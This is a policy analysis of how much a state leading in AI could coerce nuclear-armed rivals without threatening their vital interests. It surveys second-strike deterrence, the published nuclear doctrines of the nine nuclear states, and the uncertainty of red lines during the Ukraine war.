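# What an AI Leader Could Coerce from Nuclear-Armed Rivals Without Threatening Their Vital Interests

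## What an AI leader might demand, and what limits it

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none of them has ever conquered another. Some writers ask whether advanced AI could change that. A state whose AI systems did much of the work of scientists, engineers and soldiers might become far richer and better armed than any rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) see some chance that the United States will acquire such systems well before anyone else, partly because a small early lead in AI may widen on its own. An AI leader is a state well ahead of its rivals in AI and in the economic and military strength it draws from AI. Its nuclear-armed rivals would still be able to destroy its cities, so it is unclear how much it could make them do.

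Coercion is the use of threats or limited harm to make another state act or refrain from acting. Unlike brute force, it needs the target's cooperation. An army can take a province without the government's agreement, but a tariff or a threatened cyberattack works only when the other government decides that giving way is better than resisting. Strategists since Thomas Schelling, the American economist who wrote *Arms and Influence* (1966), have split coercion into two forms. Deterring a state means persuading it not to act, by convincing it that the act would fail or that the punishment would outweigh the gain. Compelling a state means making it act or stop something it is already doing.

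Compelling a rival is usually harder than deterring it, because a government that yields to a compelling threat has to back down in public and then wonder what the next demand will be. To heed a deterrent threat, it only has to do nothing, and it can say it never meant to act. Most of what an AI leader might want from a rival, such as opening a market, abandoning an ally or closing a laboratory, would have to be compelled.

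Nuclear weapons limit coercion mainly through second-strike capability, the ability to respond to a nuclear attack with devastating nuclear retaliation. The number of warheads that would survive an attack matters more than the number a state owns. The United States spreads its weapons across missile silos, bombers and submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also have missiles that move on trucks. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in March 2026, the security analyst Sam Winter-Levy said one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine might gain nothing worthwhile. When two states both have such forces, a first strike by either is suicidal.

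A state's vital interests are those it would risk nuclear war to protect, usually its survival, territory and nuclear forces. Outsiders can only estimate which interests qualify, because that depends on what a government would do in a crisis that has not happened yet. Official nuclear doctrines help a little, though governments tend to keep them vague.

### Why resolve counts for more than power

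Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, first published in *Foreign Affairs*, that nuclear weapons would limit what an AI leader could extract. Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani directed technology and national security policy at the White House. They explained the argument in more detail in the 80,000 Hours interview.

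If the weaker state has second-strike forces, it can devastate the stronger one no matter how far it lags in drones, factories or software. In any serious dispute, it can therefore raise the chance of nuclear war, deliberate or accidental, for both sides. The outcome then depends on which side will run more risk over the issue, which Winter-Levy calls the balance of nerves, as opposed to the balance of power. States run more risk over things they care more about, and a government facing a demand for its territory, or for its own removal, will nearly always care more than the government making the demand. Superior strength therefore still helps a state enforce lesser demands, but extra strength adds very little when the demands threaten the target's vital interests, because the target can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war instead of fighting conventionally.

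The political scientist James Fearon reaches the same conclusion in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. With nuclear weapons, he writes, it resembles an auction in which the bids are nuclear risk or limited nuclear damage, and a state that is losing on the battlefield can still bid.

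Lalwani and Winter-Levy note that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet Washington struggles to get Moscow to do what it wants. If two economies start out equal and one gains 10% on the other every year, it takes about 28 years to open a gap of 15 to one. An AI leader would therefore need extraordinary growth to gain an economic edge over China as large as the one that has given the United States so little influence over Russia. The American economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and Pyongyang has not given way on the issues it cares about either. Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information operations in coercing nuclear-armed opponents as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

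The comparison does not show how much of Russia's resistance is due to its nuclear weapons, though. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also cite Vietnam and the Taliban, which had no nuclear weapons and still outlasted the United States, so some of Russia's resistance may have little to do with its arsenal. This does not undermine their conclusion and may even strengthen it, since it suggests that a determined opponent is hard to compel whether or not nuclear weapons limit the pressure a rival can apply.

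The ceiling also protects the weaker state less than it might seem to. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, argues that nuclear threats against a state that can strike back lack credibility partly because carrying them out would be suicidal. Nobody would believe a government that threatened nuclear war over a tariff. The weaker state's nuclear weapons therefore help it only when the stakes are so high that the AI leader believes it might risk nuclear war. In all other disputes it has to rely on its non-nuclear strength, where the AI leader has the advantage.

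An AI leader also doesn't need a rival's consent for everything it wants. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States' existence. Nuclear powers generally don't use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, and the side with stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win them. On their account, a state that lost the AI race would therefore lose the power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

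All of this holds only while second-strike forces survive, and the rest of this analysis assumes they do. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts that they will. By the mid-2030s, Pimpale argues, AI could cut the leader's cost of military hardware about tenfold, making it affordable to track submarines by satellite and underwater drone and to build interceptors for less than the missiles they destroy. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that a threatened state might not be able to adapt in time. The United States, for example, formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031.

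Fearon and Winter-Levy both think a disarming strike is unlikely. Thousands of steps would have to go right at once, with no chance of a full rehearsal, and defenders could respond with measures as cheap as decoys and netting over roads. Lalwani and Winter-Levy allow for one exception, a jump in AI capability so sudden that rivals have no time to adapt.

### Subnuclear dominance, strategic monopoly and decisive strategic advantage

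*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two kinds of AI-driven supremacy that are often conflated. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. The paper's examples are an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance itself and leave rivals subject to one state's will. This would require something like the ability to see submarines through the ocean, locate every mobile launcher, or stop any retaliatory missile.

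"Subdue" may overstate what a cyberweapon could do to an adversary with nuclear weapons. Wrecking a country's power, water and hospitals together would threaten its survival, and could push it to the point of using nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the weapon would therefore be useful mainly as a threat or in limited attacks, and the threat would have the same upper limit as any other. "Subdue" fits much better for states without nuclear weapons.

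The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 to mean superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Patell and Guest define it as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* uses the term more narrowly, for the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A state could have this narrower advantage without dominating the world. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor dictated terms to the world.

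The strategic monopoly of Hendrycks and his co-authors and Pimpale's version of decisive advantage both require the leader to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explicitly sets the same condition for what it calls a decisive military advantage. Subnuclear dominance does not require defeating those forces, and it is the most an AI leader could hope for, at least at first, if its rivals can still launch a second strike.

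### Which demands fall below the ceiling

Demands differ in how close they come to a rival's vital interests. The order below is a judgement based on the arguments above, and each row covers a range of cases.

| Demand | What the rival would give up | Position relative to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Market access and lower tariffs | Income and protection for its industries | Plainly below |
| Adoption of the leader's technical standards | Fees and some control over its own networks | Plainly below |
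| Limits on technology it may buy or sell | Growth and some military modernisation | Mostly below |
| Foreign-policy concessions | Allies, influence, outcomes in proxy wars | Below in most cases, disputed in some |
| Limits on its own AI programme | Its chance of catching up, perhaps its means of protecting its deterrent | Disputed |
| Territory | Marginal claims, or part of the homeland | Disputed for marginal claims, plainly above for the homeland |
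| Change of regime | The rulers' hold on power, perhaps their lives | Plainly above |

The first two demands would cost a rival money and reduce its autonomy, but no government could credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons over them. Nuclear weapons therefore would not decide whether demands below the ceiling succeed. A rival could still refuse, retaliate with tariffs of its own, or agree and then cheat.

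An AI leader can refuse to sell chips to a rival without the rival's agreement. But if it demands that the rival stop buying chips elsewhere, or stop selling its own equipment to third countries, the rival has to comply, and the leader would have to offer something in return or use coercion. The stakes in both cases are mostly economic, but they rise if the rival's nuclear forces depend on the technology, as with early-warning sensors.

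Some foreign-policy concessions would be easier to coerce than others. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and by the same logic, many of a rival's distant commitments would be vulnerable to coercion. But Fearon lists Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as places where nuclear powers have cared enough to create a real danger of nuclear war, and each lies outside the homeland of at least one party.

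How the leader enforces a demand also matters. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports on simulations with AI models in which nuclear first use tended to come when defeat in a regional war looked imminent, well before national collapse. Tabletop exercises also suggested thresholds that were "critical but not existential". Neither models nor players in an exercise face real destruction, so this is weak evidence about what national leaders would do. But if the pattern holds, an AI leader that enforced a modest demand by routing a rival's army could push the rival to its nuclear threshold, even if the rival would never have fought a nuclear war over the demand itself.

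Analysts disagree most about demands concerning the rival's own AI programme. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) as a threat to their survival, and would sabotage its datacentres to prevent it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks this argument into separate claims and reviews the grounds for doubting each. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, an AI leader that ordered a rival to halt its AI work would be asking it to accept the outcome it feared most. The demand looks much less drastic on Fearon's reasoning. If nobody can safely invade a state whose nuclear weapons survive, that state could fall behind in AI and lose wealth and influence, but it would still exist.

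A cap on a rival's AI work raises the same dispute over second-strike survival. The more a rival fears that AI will expose its submarines and launchers, the more it needs its own AI to keep them hidden, and the closer a cap comes to a demand for disarmament. The fear can have this effect even if it is mistaken. Patell and Guest think a dominating advantage may never be technically possible, but they warn that governments that believe in it could still take extreme preventive action. A rival would presumably accept a limit on both sides more readily than a ban on itself alone.

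An AI leader is more likely to gain peripheral territory than part of a rival's homeland. Fearon expects that early users of AI-driven weapons could in some cases take or hold "marginal territory" even against a nuclear-armed opponent, depending on which side cares more. He does not think AI will do much to help a state seize large amounts of territory from such an opponent, and Goldstein and Salib expect that threats to invade American soil will still be deterred.

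Regime change ranks highest because the people who would have to comply also control the weapons. In Fearon's example, Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than China, the United States or South Korea cares about ending his family's rule. An AI leader would be unlikely to demand regime change openly. It might instead run influence operations inside the rival's territory with a lesser aim, such as weakening support for a war, and the rival's rulers would have to guess whether the real aim was to overthrow them.

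## What nuclear doctrines count as vital interests

Governments publish nuclear doctrines partly to warn rivals when they would consider using nuclear weapons, so doctrines are the first place to look for the interests an AI leader could not safely threaten. Eight of the nine nuclear states have given some public account of their conditions, while Israel has never confirmed that it has the weapons. China and India promise "no first use", meaning they would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, though India makes an exception for biological and chemical attacks. The other six reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first.

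| State and text | First use allowed? | Triggers named | Economic, cyber or infrastructure attack mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (2024 doctrine) | Yes | Attack with weapons of mass destruction; ballistic missile launch or mass air attack; conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territory; disruption of nuclear response | Infrastructure, if its loss would disrupt nuclear response. Blocked transport routes appear only as a risk |
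| China (2025 white paper) | No | Nuclear attack | Not as a trigger |
| United States (2018 and 2022 reviews) | Yes | "Extreme circumstances" involving its own or its allies' vital interests | Infrastructure and nuclear command systems in 2018; unspecified "strategic-level" attacks in 2022 |
| France (2026 speech) | Yes | Threats to vital interests, left undefined | Not as a trigger, though a 2006 speech mentioned strategic supplies |
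| United Kingdom (2021 and 2025 reviews) | Yes | Extreme circumstances of self-defence, including defence of NATO allies | Only in a caveat about emerging technologies |
| India (2003 statement) | Only after a major biological or chemical attack | Nuclear, biological or chemical attack on India or its forces | No |
| Pakistan (2002 interview) | Yes | Large loss of territory; large loss of land or air forces; economic strangulation; domestic destabilisation | Economic strangulation, explicitly |
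| North Korea (2022 law) | Yes | Actual or imminent attack on leaders, nuclear command or strategic sites; need to control a war's course; crisis threatening the state's existence | Strategic sites, if the attack is military |

### Russia, the United States and North Korea

Russia has the most detailed doctrine, and President Vladimir Putin approved the current version in November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) is the official English translation of the document, which many analysts call the Basic Principles. Several of its conditions for using nuclear weapons concern incoming missiles, aircraft or weapons of mass destruction, which an AI leader would be unlikely to use to win a trade concession.

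Conventional aggression is harder to classify. Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack on itself or Belarus "creates a critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The new threshold is much lower on paper, because a state can lose a border district and still exist. But it still requires aggression with conventional weapons, so sanctions don't meet it, however severe, and on a literal reading neither does a cyberattack.

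Russia also allows nuclear use after "actions" against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. That wording does not specify a type of weapon, so a cyberattack that blinded Russia's early-warning radars would seem to qualify as readily as a missile strike on them. An attack on a regional power grid would qualify only if the outage reached the nuclear command system, and the attacker might not know beforehand whether it would.

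The doctrine also lists military risks that could grow into threats of aggression. These include isolating part of Russia's territory by blocking vital transport links, and attacking facilities whose destruction could cause environmental or social disaster. The obvious candidate for isolation is Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. Moscow says nuclear deterrence should neutralise these risks but does not make them conditions for nuclear use, so a blockade of Kaliningrad would be something Russia aims to deter with nuclear weapons but not, in itself, a stated condition for using them.

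The timing of the revision is a reason not to take every word literally. Putin signed it as Ukraine struck Russia's Bryansk region with longer-range American missiles, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, judged that Moscow was trying to frighten NATO governments out of supporting Ukraine and that the danger of nuclear use in the war had not risen. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons. A government that uses its doctrine to coerce others has a reason to overstate its readiness to use nuclear weapons.

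American wording matters because the AI leader might be China and the nuclear-armed target the United States. It is unclear which American text applies. The latest formal review dates from 2022, under President Biden. *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan another and called the declaratory policy of the first Trump term "very good". Both texts limit nuclear use to extreme circumstances in defence of the vital interests of the United States, its allies and partners. They differ on what a non-nuclear attack would have to do to count as such a circumstance.

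The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* states that extreme circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or their command and warning systems. The list also covers attacks on the infrastructure of allies and partners, and the Pentagon described it as incomplete. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* interpreted the list as including a debilitating cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the Pentagon had restated existing policy and added one sentence. NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear risks, disagreed and called the addition unprecedented.

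The Biden administration removed the examples. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) says nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Officials considered pledging no first use, or declaring that the "sole purpose" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. They rejected both because competitors were building non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage, and some allies were particularly vulnerable to them.

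If AI makes cyberweapons and drones more destructive, a threatened state has more reason to extend its nuclear threats to cover them. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States already reserved the right to adjust its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states as non-nuclear strategic weapons spread. An AI leader that builds better tools of coercion could therefore lead rivals to lower their declared thresholds for nuclear use.

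North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, wrote the country's conditions for using nuclear weapons into law in September 2022. The law permits nuclear use if Pyongyang judges that an attack on the leadership, the nuclear command or important strategic sites has begun or is near, even if the attack is conventional. If an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately". The law also permits use to keep a war from dragging on, and in a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state's existence and the safety of its people. It does not specify what would have to cause such a crisis, so Kim Jong Un could stretch the clause to cover an economic collapse or a foreign-backed uprising.

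### France and the United Kingdom

French presidents have never defined France's vital interests. Charles de Gaulle deliberately left them ambiguous, and Emmanuel Macron largely kept to that tradition in his speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026). Macron also announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and a policy of "forward deterrence", according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026). The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity* presents forward deterrence as a way to give France's vital interests a European dimension, in cooperation with willing partners. An AI leader that coerced Germany or Poland would have to consider whether France saw its own vital interests at stake.

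French president Jacques Chirac came close to naming an economic interest as vital in a January 2006 speech, when he gave the security of "strategic supplies", along with the defence of allies, as an example of interests that France had to protect. He said the president would judge whether an act of aggression or blackmail against them was serious enough to affect vital interests. Critics at the time wondered if he meant oil. Nicolas Sarkozy left "strategic supplies" out of his own nuclear speech two years later.

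Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies. The 2021 Integrated Review of foreign and defence policy is deliberately ambiguous about when, how and at what scale Britain would use them, and the 2025 Strategic Defence Review did not change this. The 2021 review also promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their non-proliferation commitments, but says Britain may reconsider if weapons of mass destruction, or emerging technologies with a comparable impact, make that necessary. This caveat concerns only non-nuclear states, so it doesn't apply to an AI leader that has nuclear weapons, but it suggests that British officials can imagine a new technology doing comparable damage to weapons of mass destruction.

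### China, India and the status of Taiwan

China's latest statement, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), is the simplest. It commits China to no first use "at any time and under any circumstances". The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the paper the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in about 20 years. The paper also criticizes countries that pursue decoupling, cut supply chains and restrict technology in the name of non-proliferation, measures much like those an AI leader would use, but it attaches no nuclear threat to any of them.

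China's no-first-use pledge makes no exception for Taiwan. China calls Taiwan a "core interest", a political label for matters on which it refuses to compromise. A 2011 Chinese white paper on peaceful development listed sovereignty, territorial integrity and national reunification as core interests, and Xi Jinping told Joe Biden in 2022 that Taiwan was at the very core of them. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes. China has therefore declared that it would fight over Taiwan but would not use nuclear weapons first.

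China's core interests are much broader than its conditions for using nuclear weapons. Its 2011 list of core interests includes its political system and the basic safeguards for sustained economic and social development. A chip embargo that slowed Chinese growth for a decade could fit under the last item. If an AI leader treated every core interest as a nuclear red line, it could hardly press China on anything.

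Some observers outside China doubt that it would keep its no-first-use pledge if it were losing a war over Taiwan. In 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a Chinese major general, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired precision weapons at targets on Chinese territory. The foreign ministry said he was giving a personal view. China's leaders could quickly abandon the pledge, so an AI leader cannot rely on it in an extreme crisis. But the pledge is still some evidence that China would avoid nuclear threats in lesser disputes, because even hinting at nuclear use after decades of promising the opposite would hurt Beijing diplomatically.

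India's cabinet published its doctrine in January 2003. India would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, and the retaliation would be "massive". The one exception is a major biological or chemical attack, for which India keeps the option of nuclear retaliation. In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India had strictly followed its no-first-use policy but that the future would depend on circumstances. The 2003 statement does not mention economic pressure, sabotage or cyberattack.

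### Pakistan's economic threshold

Pakistan has never published a full doctrine. The nearest thing to one is a report from early 2002 by two Italian physicists, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini, who had interviewed Pakistani officials while Indian and Pakistani armies faced each other across the border. Their most important source was Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the arsenal. Kidwai told them that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were for use against India alone and that, if deterrence failed, Pakistan would use them in any of four cases:

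- India attacks Pakistan and conquers a large part of its territory.
- India destroys a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces.
- India proceeds to the economic strangling of Pakistan.
- India pushes Pakistan into political destabilisation or creates large-scale internal subversion.

The first two cases resemble conditions that other states describe. The economic and political cases have no close equivalent elsewhere, because they cover pressure that need not involve an invasion or a battle. The report gave a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus as examples of economic strangling.

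Geography explains why Pakistan's nuclear deterrent covers economic ruin as well as invasion. Most of the country's trade goes by sea, largely through two neighbouring ports at Karachi, and most of its farmland depends on irrigation from the Indus and its tributaries, several of which flow through Indian-held territory first. India also has a much larger economy and navy. It could therefore do enormous harm without seizing land, and a Pakistani deterrent that covered only invasion would leave it free to do so. A nuclear state facing an AI leader would have the same problem on a larger scale, and it could do as Pakistan did and declare that economic ruin counts as an attack.

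Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons against a blockade may not be believable. A blockade might take weeks to empty the country's fuel tanks, and there would be no particular day on which the shortage became a threat to the nation. Nuclear use would also invite the massive retaliation that India has promised. In an April 2002 interview with *Der Spiegel*, President Pervez Musharraf set a higher bar, describing nuclear use as a last resort if Pakistan faced extinction. However, a blockading fleet is a military target far from any city, so a threat to strike it is more believable than a threat to destroy Delhi over a fuel shortage.

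India has recently moved towards Pakistan's water threshold. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended its participation in the Indus Waters Treaty, which had divided the rivers between the two countries since 1960. Pakistan's National Security Committee replied that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war and respond "across the complete spectrum of national power". The two countries fought a four-day conflict in May, and neither used nuclear weapons. The episode tested the threshold only weakly, because India lacked the dams and canals to hold back most of the water. Still, Pakistan's declared economic threshold did not stop India from taking a first legal step towards it.

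Pakistan also has non-nuclear responses. The Indian news site *ThePrint* reported that Field Marshal Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief, told guests at a dinner in Florida in August 2025 that Pakistan would wait for India to build a dam and then destroy it with missiles. If that is the plan, economic strangling would lead first to a conventional strike, and Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if the resulting war went badly.

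Pakistan's threshold for domestic destabilisation seems to be meant even less literally. Pakistani governments have accused India for years of arming separatists in Balochistan, the country's largest province, but have never treated this as grounds for nuclear use. The subversion may have been too small, or perhaps no government wants to start a nuclear war over a covert campaign it cannot conclusively prove. Either way, it would evidently take much more than ordinary interference to cross this threshold.

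Kidwai's thresholds offer Pakistan limited protection against an AI leader other than India because they are over 20 years old, come from an interview, and concern only India. They matter more for showing that a nuclear state can extend its declared vital interests to cover its economy.

### Why governments keep the wording vague

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all say they are deliberately vague about when they would use nuclear weapons. American officials wrote in 2018 that they would "retain some ambiguity" about what might lead to a nuclear response. Russia lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles of deterrence.

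Governments keep their nuclear thresholds vague mainly because a precise threshold would show rivals how far they could go without risking nuclear retaliation. If the United States announced that it would consider nuclear use after a cyberattack that killed 10,000 people, an attacker could plan one that would kill 5,000. Vagueness also lets a government avoid a humiliating choice between carrying out a threat and abandoning it, since nobody can prove that its threshold was crossed. And a vague threshold covers weapons that don't exist yet, which is useful when nobody knows what AI will make possible.

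The main risks of leaving vital interests vague are accidents and lost credibility. A rival can cross a line by mistake because it did not know where the line was. It can also decide that a threat covering almost anything is not credible for any particular interest, and allies may doubt it too. Precision has drawbacks as well. In October 2022, Macron told French television that a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine would not engage France's fundamental interests, and critics complained that he had given away information to Moscow.

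China has taken a clearer position by pledging not to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge gives rivals less reason to fear a Chinese first strike, and so less reason to attack Chinese nuclear forces early in a crisis. But it also means China has no declared nuclear response to conventional defeat, cyberattack or blockade. An AI leader that took the pledge at face value would feel freer to use these forms of pressure against China than against Russia.

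### Declared policy and operational plans

A nuclear doctrine is a public message, and the secret plans that military commanders would execute can change even if the doctrine does not. In the United States, the president approves guidance on how to use nuclear weapons, and the defense secretary reviews and approves the plans based on it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review informed new guidance in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

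The Pentagon is revising that guidance again. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reported in August that Colby was leading the review and that the Pentagon would not release it to the public. He said he feared a regional war with local nuclear use more than a mass attack on the United States, and he wanted more "rational nuclear options". Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed. If the review gives a president more ways to use a few small weapons in a war over Taiwan, a rival who read only the public policy would not see that change.

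Secret Russian military files suggest that officers considered using nuclear weapons at a much earlier stage of a war than their government publicly indicated. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on 29 of these files, dating from 2008 to 2014, which included war-game scenarios and criteria for using tactical nuclear weapons. The criteria included the loss of a fifth of Russia's ballistic missile submarines, the loss of three airfields, and the loss of three or more cruisers. For most of that period, Russia's public doctrine reserved a nuclear response to a conventional attack for threats to the existence of the state. The files are old, however, and planners' criteria do not bind a president.

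China's forces are also in tension with its declared policy. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that US intelligence alleges China has put intercontinental missiles in about a third of the silos at its new missile bases, while Beijing claims to keep its arsenal at the minimum level it needs. The white paper also mentions improvements in early warning and rapid response. Together these could let China launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they landed, which would strain its no-first-use pledge without clearly breaking it. A 2004 Chinese military textbook went further and discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if a stronger enemy prepared conventional strikes on nuclear power plants, dams or major cities.

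Operational plans matter most once shooting has started. They contain little about sanctions or export controls, because military planners prepare for attacks. An AI leader that used only economic pressure would therefore face less uncertainty from secret plans than one that used even limited force.

### Which coercive instruments cross a declared line

Tariffs, export controls, technical standards and refusal of access to AI systems fall outside every declared trigger. Ordinary financial sanctions do too, with Pakistan as a partial exception. Pakistan's examples of economic strangling are physical, but a financial cutoff that left it unable to import fuel would have a similar effect, and Pakistan could say so. France could in theory revive Chirac's remark about strategic supplies. No government has said that falling behind economically or technologically would justify nuclear use.

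Russia and North Korea have declared that they may use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on their nuclear forces or command systems, and the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review lists such attacks among the circumstances that could lead to American nuclear use. The effect of an attack matters more than the method, so an AI leader should expect a cyberattack on these systems to carry the same risk as a bombing raid. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, even in response to such attacks. Relying on those pledges would be reckless, because a government that believes it is about to lose its deterrent has a very strong reason to abandon them.

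It is unclear whether a blockade counts as a threat to vital interests. Pakistan names it as an example of strangulation. Russia's doctrine lists the blocking of vital transport links as a risk rather than a trigger for nuclear use, but a blockade enforced with conventional weapons could become a critical threat to sovereignty, which is a trigger. The American, British and French texts could be read to include a blockade that caused mass hunger and exclude one that only raised prices. China's no-first-use pledge rules out a nuclear response, but a blockade of China would probably lead to naval fighting, during which its leaders might reconsider the pledge.

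Whether crippling civilian infrastructure counts as an attack on vital interests is at least as unclear. The United States explicitly included it in 2018 but used vaguer language in 2022. Russia includes it only if it would impair the country's nuclear response or if a conventional attack threatens the state's sovereignty or territory. North Korea's law refers to a fatal military attack on strategic sites, and a cyberattack may or may not count as military. None of these doctrines mentions sabotage of a rival's AI datacentres, so whether they cover it is also uncertain. A datacentre is infrastructure in the American sense, but destroying one would not disrupt a nuclear response unless the military depended on it.

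Only Pakistan lists covert efforts to destabilise its government as a trigger for nuclear use, although North Korea's clause on the state's existence could be read broadly enough to cover such efforts. An AI leader can learn little about this from the published doctrines.

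## Why red lines are uncertain, and what crossing them has shown

A red line is a specific act that a state says, or others believe, would lead it to respond severely. Doctrines contain some red lines, and governments draw others in speeches, private warnings and troop movements. To get as much as it could without a nuclear war, an AI leader would need to know where its rival's red lines actually were, but often the rival's own government would not know.

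Governments bluff because threats are easy to make and sometimes work. Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich's *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) concludes that most were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. Even a change in readiness can be a bluff. The Soviet Union put its missile forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days in 1969, during a border conflict with China, yet Perkovich cites a study that found no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a strike. *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that much Russian nuclear talk is meant for Russians, who see the arsenal as proof that their country is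 still a great power.

A government may also not know its own limits. Leaders can rehearse a crisis, but they don't know how they will feel when an army is collapsing and their own position is in danger. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) draws on research by economists and psychologists who found that people sometimes discover what they prefer only by making a choice and looking back at it. It suggests that if this is true of presidents, even perfect intelligence about Putin's current intentions would not reveal what he would do if he thought he was losing.

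Limits also change during a crisis. People who face a certain loss tend to take bigger gambles to avoid it. After Ukraine routed Russian forces around Kharkiv in September 2022, Putin mobilised 300,000 men despite the risk of unrest at home. Russia's declared threshold for using nuclear weapons was low in the early 2000s, when its army was weak, rose as the army modernised, and fell again in 2024, in the third year of a costly war.

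### Western weapons and Russian warnings, 2022–2023

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of what happens when a nuclear power's warnings are ignored. On the day of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, but he did not define interference. President Biden ruled out sending American troops or enforcing a no-fly zone, and then had to decide how far he could go in arming Ukraine.

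Biden increased military aid to Ukraine one step at a time. The United States first sent shoulder-fired missiles, and in mid-2022 it added HIMARS, mobile rocket launchers, with rockets that could not reach far into Russia. Patriot air defences and Western tanks followed in early 2023. In May of that year Britain supplied Storm Shadow missiles that could reach Crimea, and Biden approved training for Ukrainian pilots on F-16 fighters. Officials waited to see how Moscow responded to each step before taking the next. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, an academic study, calls this "salami-slicing".

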